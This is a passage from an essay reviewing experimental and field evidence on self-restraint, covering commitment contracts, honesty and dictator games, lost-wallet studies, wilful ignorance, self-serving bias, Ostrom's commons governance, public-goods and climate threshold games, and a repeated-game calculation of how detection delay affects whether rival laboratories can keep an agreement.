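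This result weakens the case that people who choose a commitment, including the 28% who opened locked accounts, do so because they know themselves well. Ashraf and colleagues found that women whose survey answers showed present bias were about 16 percentage points more likely to open one, but the estimate was imprecise and they found no clear effect among men. The Indian workers are a stronger counterexample because they made the same choice repeatedly and saw its effect on their pay, which gave them more chance to learn whether a target helped them.

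### What made limits hold

These experiments mostly tested each contract as a whole, so it is hard to tell how much each feature contributed. Their designs can still be compared.

| Contract | Who applied it | What counted as a breach | Cost of a breach | Leeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locked savings | Bank | The bank simply refused early withdrawals | None needed | Documented emergencies |
| Smokers' deposits | Bank | Failing or missing a nicotine test | The whole deposit | Extra time for clients who were away |
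| Workers' targets | Employer | Too few accurate entries | Half the day's piece-rate pay | A new choice on later days |
| Instalment savings | Bank | Falling three deposits behind | A penalty the client chose | Up to two late deposits |

Probably the most important feature of these cases is that someone other than the tempted person enforced the limit. A smoker who promises himself to give 500 pesos to charity if he relapses has to enforce the promise when he is least inclined to. The bank had no such conflict, and it did not profit directly from a client's failure because forfeited deposits went to charity. Regular contact may have helped too. When the bank collected deposits from smokers each week, 12% signed up, compared with 4% when they had to visit a branch, although convenience could explain the difference.

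The other party also has to be able to detect a breach. An employer can count a typist's entries, but the bank could not monitor its clients' smoking for six months. It tested them once, on a date it arranged weeks ahead, so a smoker could pass by abstaining for a few days. Of the 29 who passed that test, only 14 passed the surprise test six months later. Some of the rest may have relapsed between the tests, and some may never have quit.

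The penalty must be large enough to outweigh the temptation, and John's savers seem to have chosen penalties that were too small. The penalty does not always have to be money. The Philippine bank supplied a box for saving coins at home and kept the only key, but the box was easy to break open. Most clients with a locked account still paid a small fee for one, and Ashraf and colleagues regard the barrier as largely psychological.

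Finally, the limit should be hard to renegotiate at the moment of temptation. The Indian workers could decline a target on another day, but they could not cancel one partway through the day. Save More Tomorrow, an American retirement plan by Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi that Ashraf and colleagues describe, is an exception. Employees agreed in advance to save part of their future pay rises and could cancel with a single form. Few did, and over 40 months participants' savings rose from 3.5% of income to 13.6%. The easy exit did little harm because leaving took some paperwork and staying in took none, whereas a smoker with a cigarette in reach finds it easier to give in than to resist.

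These conditions are hard to meet, and they differ from person to person. J-PAL (2021) reviewed twelve randomised trials of 21 commitment savings products and concluded that no single design suits everyone.

### When circumstances change

Any limit strict enough to stop someone giving in to temptation can also stop them responding to new information. The wax that protected Ulysses' crew from the Sirens would also have kept them from hearing him warn of a rock ahead. Ashraf and colleagues describe the effect of the locked accounts on clients' welfare as ambiguous, because losing access to their money may have harmed some clients even as their savings grew.

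How much this matters depends on how likely an emergency is. Suppose the man choosing between 100 and 120 might fall ill, and having the 100 at once would then be worth 300 to him. Judged a month in advance, a strict lock leaves him 20 better off if he stays well, because he gets 120 instead of 100, and 180 worse off if he falls ill, because he gets 120 instead of the equivalent of 300. The lock is worth having only if the chance of illness is below 10%.

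Fear of such losses may explain a puzzling result in *Self-Control at Work*. If workers set targets to control their later selves, they should have been keener to do so the evening before than on the morning of work, but they were about equally keen. After seeing this result, Kaur and colleagues suggested that workers hesitated in the evening because they did not yet know how fast the network would be or how long their commute would take. When there was little such uncertainty, workers did choose targets more often the evening before.

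A penalty is more flexible than a lock. If the man has set himself a penalty of 17 and falls ill, he can pay it and keep 83, which is worth far more to him than waiting. The penalty stops him from giving in to ordinary temptations but still lets him meet a serious need. This works only if emergencies feel more pressing than temptations. To a smoker in withdrawal, a cigarette may feel as urgent as medicine, and a penalty high enough to stop him might also stop someone who was really ill.

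The Philippine bank allowed for emergencies by writing exceptions into the contract. It would release locked savings early for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area if the client brought a hospital bill, a death certificate or an official's confirmation. In the first six months no client used these exceptions. Because a clerk could check the documents, a client could not withdraw her savings early just by persuading herself that her case was special. But the list covered only the emergencies the bank had thought of, so a client who lost her job would have had to wait.

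## How far do people hold back when only others would be harmed?

A saver who locks up her money protects her own future, but someone who could gain by harming a stranger has no such reason to hold back, particularly if nobody will find out. The conventional economic model predicts that this person will take the gain. Experimenters test that prediction by removing outside reasons for restraint, such as penalties, observers and the prospect of meeting again.

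In the simplest test, the dictator game, one participant (the dictator) receives a sum of money and decides how much to give a stranger, who has no say. A purely selfish dictator would give nothing. In *Dictator Games* (2011), Christoph Engel pooled results from 616 versions of the game and found that dictators gave away 28% on average. About 36% gave nothing, 17% split the money equally and 5% gave it all away.

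The setting changes these figures a great deal. When Elizabeth Hoffman and colleagues arranged in the 1990s that not even the experimenter could tell who had given what, giving fell by about half. When Iris Bohnet and Bruno Frey let dictators see the recipient and learn something about them, the average gift rose to 52%. In John List's ordinary game (2007), 71% of dictators gave something, but only 35% did when they could also take a dollar from the recipient. Engel had found no significant effect of the option to take across his whole collection, but Zhang and Ortmann (2014) rechecked his analysis and did find one, according to FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in a database of replications. Some of the generosity in these games therefore seems to be a response to what the situation appears to call for. Giving nothing looks mean when the only alternative is to give, but decent when the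 dictator could also have taken money.

### Lies that nobody can trace

Fischbacher and Heusi (2008) asked people to roll a die in private and report the result. Reporting a 1 to 5 earned that number of Swiss francs, and reporting a 6 earned nothing. Participants could lie without risk, but the group's reports still show roughly how many did. Among 600 honest people, about 100 would report a 6. If only 48 do, and nobody falsely reports a 6, then about 52 of the 100 people who rolled one must have lied, though the experimenter cannot tell which ones. The method probably overstates lying in the group as a whole, because people who roll the worst number have the most to gain from a lie.

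Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019), in *The Truth About Lies*, combined 565 experiments of four kinds, with 44,050 choices in all.

| Task | What participants can lie about | What reveals the lying | Estimated share who lied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die roll | The number rolled | Too few reports of the worst number | 52% at most |
| Coin flip | Which side came up | Too many reports of the winning side | About 30% |
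| Matrix task | How many number puzzles they solved | A hidden code linking the claim to the worksheet | 48% |
| Sender–receiver game | Which option pays another participant more | The message itself | 51% |

Many liars take less than they could. When a die paid between $1 and $6, the average claim was equivalent to $4.24. Honest reports would average $3.50, so participants took 74 cents of the $2.50 they could have gained by lying, or about 30%. Across the 90 studies covered in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019), people gave up on average about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In the original die experiment, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2013) estimated that 39% of participants were completely honest and about 20% lied as much as they could. Others apparently lied by claiming 4 instead of 5, which paid more. This is hard to explain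 unless they wanted to look honest, at least to themselves.

The effect of higher stakes is less clear. Abeler and colleagues found little change in lying when the largest payment rose from a few cents to $50. Gerlach and colleagues found a small effect in two of their four tasks. For each extra dollar, the rate of false messages in sender–receiver games was about one percentage point higher, and the rate of lying in coin flips was about half a point higher. Nobody in these experiments stood to gain a fortune, so the results are weak evidence of how people behave when they do.

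In sender–receiver games, a believed lie takes money from another participant, whereas most of the lies above took it only from a research budget. About half of the senders lied anyway. Larger harm reduced lying only slightly, by about one percentage point for each extra dollar the receiver could lose.

Laboratory experiments may also exaggerate dishonesty. Gerlach and colleagues estimated that 49% of participants lied in laboratories and 26% in field experiments, although the mix of tasks differed between the two settings. The gap was 15 percentage points after they controlled for such differences. They also found signs of publication bias in almost all their measures, and 77% of the experiments used students. It is therefore too simple to say either that half of people lie when they can or that most people are honest when nobody is looking.

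### Lost wallets

Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues (2019), in *Civic honesty around the globe*, tested this outside the laboratory. Their assistants handed transparent wallets to employees at banks, hotels, post offices, museums and public offices in 355 cities in 40 countries. Each assistant said that somebody must have lost the wallet, then left in a hurry. The wallets contained a key, a grocery list and business cards with an email address unique to that wallet. Some also held local money worth $13.45. The researchers recorded whether anyone emailed the owner within 100 days.

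If employees were weighing only their own gain, they should have reported fewer of the wallets with money in them. They reported more. Across 17,303 wallets, the share rose from 40% without money to 51% with it, and the direction was the same in 38 of the 40 countries. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, the researchers also tried a larger sum:

| Money in the wallet | Share reported |
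|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| $13.45 | 61% |
| $94.15 | 72% |

Fear of being caught does not seem to explain why employees were more likely to report wallets that held money, because witnesses, security cameras and differences in American lost-property law did not meaningfully change the effect. Employees also returned the cash, as more than 98% of it was still there when the researchers collected a sample of the reported wallets. Concern for the owner explains part of the result, since employees were 9 percentage points more likely to report a wallet with money if it also contained a key, which is useful only to the owner. Cohn and colleagues attribute the effect of money mainly to people's reluctance to see themselves as thieves. Survey respondents said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held.

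When the researchers asked 299 members of the public to predict the American results, 64% wrongly thought that reporting would fall as the money increased. So did 49% of 279 leading academic economists. This error matters in an assurance game because parties who underestimate one another's restraint may abandon their own.

Scientific American points out that the experiment did not test passers-by who find a wallet on the street. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics teaching site at the University of Texas, suggests that the assistant set an example by handing the wallet in. That could raise reporting overall, but it does not explain why wallets with money were reported more often than wallets without it. It is also unclear why any given wallet went unreported, since a busy clerk may have forgotten to write. This makes it harder to compare countries, whose average reporting rates ranged from 14% to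 76%. When Yang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in China, they found that many employees who sent no email had still kept the wallet safe for its owner.

Even in the most favourable condition, people did not report 28% of the wallets. A 72% reporting rate is a good result for anyone who expected theft, but it is far below the 99% reliability that proved inadequate when there are a hundred actors and a single lapse is ruinous.

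### Choosing not to know

Employees with a wallet in front of them could hardly avoid seeing that keeping it would hurt someone. Harm is often easier to overlook. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) describes a game in which people could decide whether to find out if their choice would harm someone else. The decision-maker chooses between A, which pays them $6, and B, which pays them $5. The other person's payoff depends on which of two equally likely versions of the game is being played.

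| | Conflicting interests | Shared interests |
|---|---|---|
| **Choose A** | $6 for you, $1 for the other | $6 for you, $5 for the other |
| **Choose B** | $5 for you, $5 for the other | $5 for you, $1 for the other |

When participants knew that their interests conflicted with the other person's, about three quarters gave up a dollar so that the other person would get $5. In another condition, the computer hid the other person's payoffs, and participants could reveal them at no cost by clicking a button. Only a little over a third of those whose interests did conflict then gave up the dollar. The groups were small, but *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) confirmed the pattern in a double-blind experiment.

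Someone who leaves the button alone and picks A gives the other person $3 on average. Picking B without looking would give them the same, so the choice itself does no expected harm. But a fair-minded person who looks can guarantee the other person $5, at an average cost to themselves of 50 cents. Staying ignorant therefore costs the other person $2 on average, and the decision-maker never has to refuse them anything.

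*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu et al., 2023) is a meta-analysis of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in a game that tests whether people choose to learn how their decisions affect others. When this information was easy to get but optional, 40% of participants avoided it, and altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common than when participants received it automatically. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports that the share who stayed ignorant ranged from 16% to 73% across 14 studies that used this game.

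Some of that ignorance is not strategic. Grossman and Hua note that inattention or limited memory may account for a sizable part of it, and several studies, including some in Norway, found no effect. Far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose actively between looking and not looking, and fewer still when the information appeared unless they declined it. But inattention cannot be the whole explanation, because people readily clicked the button when ignorance no longer gave them an excuse. The effect of defaults is encouraging for institutional design, because a rule that puts evidence of harm in front of decision-makers removes an excuse even if they are no less selfish.

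### Coming to believe what pays

People can weigh facts in their own favour even when those facts are in plain view. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein describe experiments based on a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Pairs of students took the two sides, read the same file and tried to settle. Before negotiating, they also predicted what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. Students playing the motorcyclist predicted an award about $14,500 higher, on average, than students playing the driver. In a later version, 28% of pairs who learned their roles before reading the file failed to settle, compared with 6% of pairs who learned them afterwards. The bias apparently arose during the reading, since both groups had the same incentives when they bargained.

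Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) found the same tendency outside the laboratory in *Self-Persuasion*. International debating competitions assign speakers to a side at random, so the two sides should hold the same opinions on average. After debaters learned which side they would argue, their beliefs about the relevant facts shifted towards that side and they became more confident in the strength of its case. The shift was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of hearing opposing arguments and when the researchers multiplied the reward for accurate answers by ten.

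These debaters were probably not lying, since misreporting their beliefs would have cost them money. Someone with a stake in a project may likewise examine its dangers and sincerely conclude that they are small. Sincerity is therefore weak evidence of good judgement, including when company leaders assess the risks of their own products.

A made-up example shows how much a stake can matter. Suppose that a risk is equally likely to be small or large, and that an expert with no stake judges it correctly 80% of the time, whichever it is. Her reassurances and her warnings are then each right 80% of the time. Now suppose she has a stake that turns half of her "large" verdicts into sincere "small" ones. She will call the risk small in 90% of the cases where it is small and in 60% of those where it is large, so her reassurances are right only 60% of the time. Her remaining warnings are still right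 80% of the time.

Asking several people with the same stake may not help much, because if they have all reassured one another, their opinions are far less informative than the same number of independent ones. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, a paper on how people manipulate what they know, points out that biased beliefs are much easier to maintain when all of a person's peers share them.

### Do reflection, expertise or disclosure help?

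Warning people about self-serving bias does not seem to reduce it, which suggests that a lack of careful thought is not the only cause. Babcock and Loewenstein describe a test in which students read about the bias before they negotiated. The students then expected their opponents to be biased, but the two sides' predictions were no closer together. Writing an essay in support of the other side's case did not help either. Asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case did help. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of pairs who received no such instruction. Reflection can therefore reduce the bias, but apparently only when people consider the weaknesses of their own position, which those with a stake seldom choose to do.

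Expertise does not reliably prevent self-serving judgments. The debaters had long practice in seeing both sides of a question. Babcock and Loewenstein also report on teachers' pay negotiations in Pennsylvania, where experienced negotiators had real money at stake. Union and school-board presidents named the districts they thought comparable to their own. The union presidents listed better-paid districts than the board presidents did, and strikes were more common where the lists differed more. Experts may make fewer mistakes from ignorance, but they can still choose comparisons that favour their own side.

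Disclosing a conflict of interest can make biased advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had advisers help other participants estimate the value of a jar of coins. Advisers who earned more when the estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more when it was high suggested about $20 if their interest was secret and $24 if they had to disclose it. The people they advised allowed for some of the bias, but not enough. Disclosure may have made the advisers feel free to exaggerate. It worked better in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), where Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and those who would have to disclose it avoided it more often. Disclosure therefore seems more useful for discouraging conflicts of interest than for correcting the judgements people make when advisers have them.

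Another popular remedy, having people sign an honesty statement at the top of a form instead of the bottom, has lost its main evidence. Shu and colleagues (2012) reported that people lie less when they sign at the top, but the original team failed to reproduce the effect in 2020. The journal *PNAS* retracted the paper in 2021, after the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the data in one of its experiments, on car insurance. The 2012 findings should not count as evidence that the remedy works.

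### Does power make people more selfish?

In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone* (Bendahan and colleagues, 2015), leaders decided how much money they and their followers would earn, and they could enrich themselves in ways that shrank the group's total. In a first study with 478 participants, leaders did so more when they had more followers and when they had more options to choose from. A second study followed 240 participants over repeated decisions. Leaders who had scored higher on honesty beforehand were less corrupt at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. Corruption was highest among powerful leaders with high testosterone, although the testosterone result comes from a single study and needs replication.

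*Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (DeCelles et al., 2012) found more hopeful results. Feeling powerful made people more selfish if morality mattered little to how they saw themselves, but less selfish if it mattered a lot. The two studies' results may not directly conflict, because recalling a time when one felt powerful is a weak substitute for controlling other people's pay.

Privilege in general does not make people selfish either. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) delivered envelopes containing money to the wrong homes in a Dutch city, and rich households returned them more often than poor ones did. The researchers attribute much of the difference to the greater financial pressure on poor households. However, rich households do not necessarily have authority over others, so this is at best indirect evidence about power.

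Evidence from actual office-holders is harder to dismiss. *The Private Returns to Public Office* (Fisman, Schulz and Vig, 2014) used the assets that Indian candidates must declare to compare election winners with runners-up in the same constituencies. Winners' assets grew 3 to 5% a year faster, even in very close races, where winners and losers should be similar people. Politicians may hide assets, so the declarations could understate the gains. The comparison cannot show whether office changed the winners' character or gave them more to take, but the extra growth came from those who became ministers, which fits the second explanation well.

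## When do groups restrain themselves without an authority over them?

An employee who returns a lost wallet gives up a gain for a stranger who will probably never do anything for her. But neighbours who share a lake or a pasture each benefit when the others hold back, and each can see roughly whether they do. This could make restraint easier, since neighbours can reward and punish one another, or harder, since nobody wants to be the only one who holds back.

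Until the 1980s, many theorists expected groups to fail at restraining themselves without an authority over them. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that rational, self-interested people will not act in their common interest unless their group is quite small or something else, such as coercion, gives each of them a separate reason to. In a small group, one member may gain enough from a common good to provide it alone. In a large group, no single contribution makes a noticeable difference, so everyone leaves it to others to contribute.

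The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968) that people will overuse a resource that is open to all. He imagined a shared pasture where a herdsman who adds a cow keeps the whole profit, but all the herdsmen share the damage to the grass. Suppose there are ten herdsmen, and an extra cow earns its owner $100 but costs the group $200 in lost grazing. The owner bears only $20 of that cost, so he gains $80 by adding the cow. The others have the same incentive, so they all keep adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Hardin's remedies were private ownership or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

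### Communities that managed their own commons

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom thought Hardin was right about some shared resources but wrong to generalise to the rest. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that had looked after theirs for generations. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbids villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter. A local official may fine anyone who breaks the rule and keeps half the fine. Fishers at Alanya in Turkey used to fight over the best places to fish. They eventually agreed to draw lots for starting places each September and to move one place along each day. A fisher whose turn it is at a good place will be there early and notice any intruder, so the rule takes almost no effort to enforce.

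Ostrom also studied groups that had failed, including other Turkish fisheries, and tried to work out what distinguished them from those that lasted. In her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* (2010), she recalls that she first looked for particular rules that worked everywhere. She gave up because the rules varied too much. Her team had found 27 kinds of rule about who could use a resource and 112 about what users could take. The lasting systems shared more general features, which she summarised in eight "design principles".

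*A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010) tested these principles on 91 later studies. On a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), the studies averaged 3.73. The nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, so most of the criticism came from theoretical arguments rather than field evidence. The review also examined 77 individual cases, splitting three of the principles in two. The table regroups its counts to show how often communities succeeded with and without each feature. The totals differ because many case studies did not mention every feature.

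| Feature | Successes where present | Successes where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 |
| Rules that suit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users help to change the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 |
| Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 |
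| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties that fit the seriousness of the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| Cheap local ways to settle disputes | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 |
| Government accepts users' right to organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |
| Small groups nested within larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 |

The strongest result is that people are more likely to limit their use of a shared resource when the monitors answer to them. In Nepal, households around one forest paid two guards themselves and supervised their work. At another forest, local authorities paid the guards, and the users did not supervise them. By the end of the study, people were taking too much wood from the second forest.

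These are correlations from case studies, and a researcher who already knows that a community has succeeded may look harder for the features that are supposed to explain it. Causation can also run the other way. One study of 95 Indian forests found guards more often where the forest was in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired them after seeing the damage. But the pattern for monitoring also appears in other data. Ostrom reports a study of 178 forest user groups in which those that monitored more had denser forests, even after the researchers allowed for how well organised the groups were and how heavily they depended on the forest.

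Ostrom's evidence refutes the claim that only an outside authority can prevent overuse. It gives much less support to the idea that goodwill is enough, because most of her successful communities had guards, fines and limits on membership. They had built a small authority of their own, which the government usually tolerated. Some critics think she overstated the importance of penalties. Cox and colleagues cite Frances Cleaver's research in western Zimbabwe, which found that villagers spent their time negotiating a consensus about water instead of imposing sanctions. But those villagers also shared churches, savings clubs and family ties, so anyone who took too much had a lot to lose.

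### Half of us cooperate if others do

Field studies cannot easily separate the effect of guards from the effect of family ties, so experimenters have recreated the dilemma in the laboratory. In the standard version, the public-goods game, four people each receive 20 tokens. They can keep tokens or put them into a common project, and every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four. Contributing a token therefore costs the contributor 0.6 tokens but earns the group 1.6.

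| | The other three give everything | The other three give nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **You give 20** | You end with 32 | You end with 8 |
| **You give 0** | You end with 44 | You end with 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with four players. Each player always earns more by giving nothing, but if all four give nothing, they end with 20 each instead of the 32 they would have if they all gave everything.

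Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked 44 students in Zurich how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three members of their group. In each group, one randomly chosen member's answers counted for real money. The students played only once, so they could not have been building a reputation. Half (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more as the others gave more. Another 13 gave nothing whatever the others did. Six matched the others up to about half of the tokens and then gave less as the others gave more, and three fitted none of these patterns. Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications with more than 7,000 observations and found much the same pattern.

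For the conditional cooperators, the game is closer to an assurance game than to a prisoner's dilemma, even though they would have earned more by giving nothing. This is encouraging, but most of them still tilted their contributions in their own favour. Only four of the 22 matched the others exactly, and only 12% of the entries in their tables were above an exact match.

When people play the game repeatedly, they typically start by giving about half of their tokens and then give less and less. Conditional cooperation can explain this decline even if nobody becomes more selfish. Suppose three members of a group give all 20 of their tokens in the first round and then match the other members' average from the previous round, while the fourth never gives anything. Each cooperator sees the others give 20, 20 and 0, so she gives 13.3 tokens in the second round, 8.9 in the third, and less than one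 by the ninth. Without the free rider, the three would have kept giving everything. Fischbacher and colleagues conclude that stable contributions are very unlikely among anonymous players, even if most of them are conditional cooperators.

### Punishment and talk

The only way a conditional cooperator in this game can respond to a free rider is to stop giving, which also hurts the other cooperators. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) let players pay to reduce a particular person's earnings. Players punished free riders heavily, even though it cost them money and brought them no material benefit, and the further someone fell below the group's standard, the more heavily they were punished. In the version published in 2000, more than 80% of players in fixed groups gave all their tokens by the last round when they could punish, while more than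 half gave nothing when they could not.

In a second experiment (2002), Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups so that nobody met the same person twice. Punishers therefore could not gain from a free rider giving more next time, as they might in a fixed group. Most participants still punished at least once, and contributions still rose.

But some people also punish those who contribute. In 2008, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the game with students in 16 cities around the world. When punishment was possible, players in Boston gave about 18 of their 20 tokens on average, while players in Athens gave fewer than 6. Much of the difference came from "antisocial punishment", in which players fined people who had given at least as much as they had. Some of this was probably revenge for earlier fines. Antisocial punishment was more common where surveys showed weaker disapproval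 of tax evasion and fare dodging and less confidence in the rule of law. Peer punishment therefore seems to work best where people already agree about who deserves it.

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, compared punishment with talk. Their title alludes to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote that covenants without the sword are but words. Eight players divided their tokens between a safe investment and a shared resource that paid less as more people used it. The group as a whole did best with 36 tokens in the shared resource, and standard theory predicted that self-interest would lead players to put in 64. Ostrom describes the results in her lecture:

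- Players who could neither talk nor punish overused the resource even more than the theory predicted.
- Players who could meet and talk between rounds earned much more, although they still decided in private and nothing enforced their promises. They often kept their agreements, and when the total was too high they scolded the unknown culprit.
- Players who could only fine one another used the resource better, but they fined so much that the cost substantially reduced their net earnings.
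- Groups that talked and then chose to adopt their own system of fines did best, earning 90% of the possible maximum after paying for the fines.

The last of these results may have arisen partly because the groups that could agree on a system of fines were more cooperative to begin with. Later evidence also suggests that most of the gain in cooperation came from talking. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance* (2016), Cason and Gangadharan found that punishment did not increase cooperation in a similar game, whether or not the players could also make informal agreements. The agreements were significantly more effective.

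Outside rules can even restrain people less than discussion does if the rules are poorly enforced. In a Colombian experiment that Ostrom describes, villagers who depended on local forests decided how much time to spend harvesting in an imaginary one. In five villages, they could discuss the decision face to face. In another five, the experimenters imposed the ideal limit, and each person had a 1 in 16 chance of being inspected each round. Villagers under the rule harvested more than those who could talk. The experiment didn't test strict enforcement, so it is evidence only against weakly enforced rules.

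### Why it matters how soon a breach is noticed

Repeated dealings can also restrain people who care only about their own payoffs. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma between laboratories A and B, each earns 3 a year if both hold back and 1 if both go ahead, while a laboratory that goes ahead alone earns 5. Suppose that they face this choice every year, and that each holds back until the other goes ahead, then goes ahead for ever. Game theorists call this policy the grim trigger.

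Let δ be the weight that a laboratory gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. It is lower if the laboratory is impatient, and also if the relationship might end before next year. If A always holds back, it gets 3 every year, which is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − δ).

If A goes ahead now, it gets 5 this year and 1 in every later year, which is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ).

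Holding back is at least as good when 3 ÷ (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3) ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5.

So two entirely selfish laboratories can restrain each other if next year matters at least half as much to them as this year.

This assumes that B finds out within a year. If A can instead go ahead for k years before B notices, A earns 5 a year for those k years and 1 a year afterwards, and the same calculation gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, or δᵏ ≥ 0.5. If detection takes three years, δ must be at least 0.79, because 0.79³ is about 0.5. If it takes ten years, δ must be at least 0.93.

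A delay in detection has the same effect as impatience, because later punishment counts for less. Two laboratories with a δ of 0.75 can keep an agreement if each would discover a breach within two years, but not if it would take three, even though their character and payoffs are the same in both cases. Rivals cannot easily make each other more patient, but they can agree to inspections that shorten the delay. This may be one reason why monitoring is so prominent in Ostrom's cases. At Törbel, for example, anyone can check whether a neighbour is cheating by counting his cows.

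The condition shows only that restraint is possible. If each laboratory expects the other to go ahead, both will go ahead every year, however patient they are. The grim trigger is also dangerous in practice, since one false alarm would end cooperation for good. Ostrom found no case in which harvesters used it. Milder punishments are safer but require more patience. If B responds to a breach by going ahead for one year, A gains 2 now and loses 2 next year, so this threat will not deter anyone who discounts the future at all. A two-year response is enough to deter A if δ is at least 0.62.

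### Games with a common disaster

In the public-goods game, each extra token does the same amount of good. Some common goods are all or nothing, as when a flood defence that is slightly too low fails entirely. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) designed a game of this kind to represent dangerous climate change. Six students each received €40 and could put up to €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. The target was €120, so a fair share was €20 each. If the account reached the target, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, each player had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing what they had left, depending on the version.

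| Risk of losing everything | Expected earnings if all give €20 | Expected earnings if all give nothing | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Failure in the 10% version was sensible, because averting the disaster cost more than players could expect to lose from it. The 90% results are worrying because half of the groups failed, on average by only a small margin, even though every player would have been far better off if the group had succeeded. No one could have profited by letting the group miss the target. The students could not talk to each other, and some had probably given little in the early rounds, hoping that others would make up the difference.

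Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) added uncertainty about the threshold to a game in which groups of ten could announce proposals and pledges before contributing. When players knew exactly how much was needed, most groups averted the disaster. Uncertainty about the disaster's severity made little difference. But when players knew only a range for the threshold, cooperation collapsed and groups almost always failed to avert the disaster.

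The reason is that a known threshold can make each contribution decisive. Suppose that a disaster would cost each of ten people €15, that averting it takes 150 units, and that a unit costs €1. If the group is one unit short, whoever supplies it spends €1 and avoids a €15 loss. Once the group has exactly 150 units, no one gains by withdrawing one. Now suppose that the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 units, with every value equally likely. One more unit then lowers the risk by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the person who pays for it and €1.50 to the group, so the assurance game has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which players gain by breaking their pledges.

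Evidence of a grave danger may therefore not be enough to make a group hold back. The players in the failing groups knew that a disaster was likely and how much they would lose, but they had no clearly visible limit that all of them wanted to avoid crossing.

### Expecting too little of others

Conditional cooperators can fail to cooperate just because they are too pessimistic about other people. Peter Andre and colleagues (2024) surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries about climate change. Of these, 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, but on average respondents thought only 43% of their fellow citizens would. People underestimated the true figure in every country. The economists and members of the public made a similar mistake when they expected people to keep the fuller wallets.

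If these answers are accurate, telling people the real figure should make some of them more willing to contribute. But respondents didn't have to give any money when they told an interviewer they would give up 1% of their income, so they may have exaggerated their generosity. If they did, their low opinion of others was partly correct. The survey is therefore better evidence that people misjudge others' stated willingness to contribute than that they misjudge how others will act.

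### What large, anonymous or one-off dilemmas lack

Groups restrain themselves most reliably when their members know who belongs, can talk, notice breaches quickly, can punish an offender without punishing everyone, and expect to keep dealing with one another. A village can meet all of these conditions, but many larger groups meet only some. Which conditions are missing matters more than the group's size.

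Group size mainly makes agreement and monitoring harder. Large groups can still succeed, as did some of the Spanish irrigation systems in Ostrom's book, which served thousands of farmers who belonged to smaller groups along each canal. But Cox and colleagues remain unsure whether the design principles apply at much larger scales, and several of the researchers they cite doubt it. Some also find that cooperation weakens as communities become more connected to outside markets, perhaps because people who can earn a living elsewhere have less to lose when the common resource fails.

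Anonymity removes reputation and makes it impossible to punish the right person. Ostrom accepts that the pessimistic theory is roughly correct about people who cannot communicate and know nothing of one another's reputations. A small group of large companies or governments is in a better position because its members know who their rivals are. But they may still be unable to see what those rivals are doing, and restraint can then fail because violations are detected too late, as it would among strangers.

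One-off dilemmas are harder still, especially in a race that one side can win outright, because there is no later round in which to punish anyone. Talk can still help, and so can a penalty arranged in advance, such as the trade restrictions in the treaty to protect the ozone layer. But the communities that Ostrom studied could start with small fines because a first offence did little damage. A villager who sent one cow too many to the pasture could pay the fine, take the cow home and be trusted again the next summer. A group cannot use a first offence to learn who needs watching when that offence may itself be the disaster.

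## Can competitors racing for a dangerous technology slow down together?

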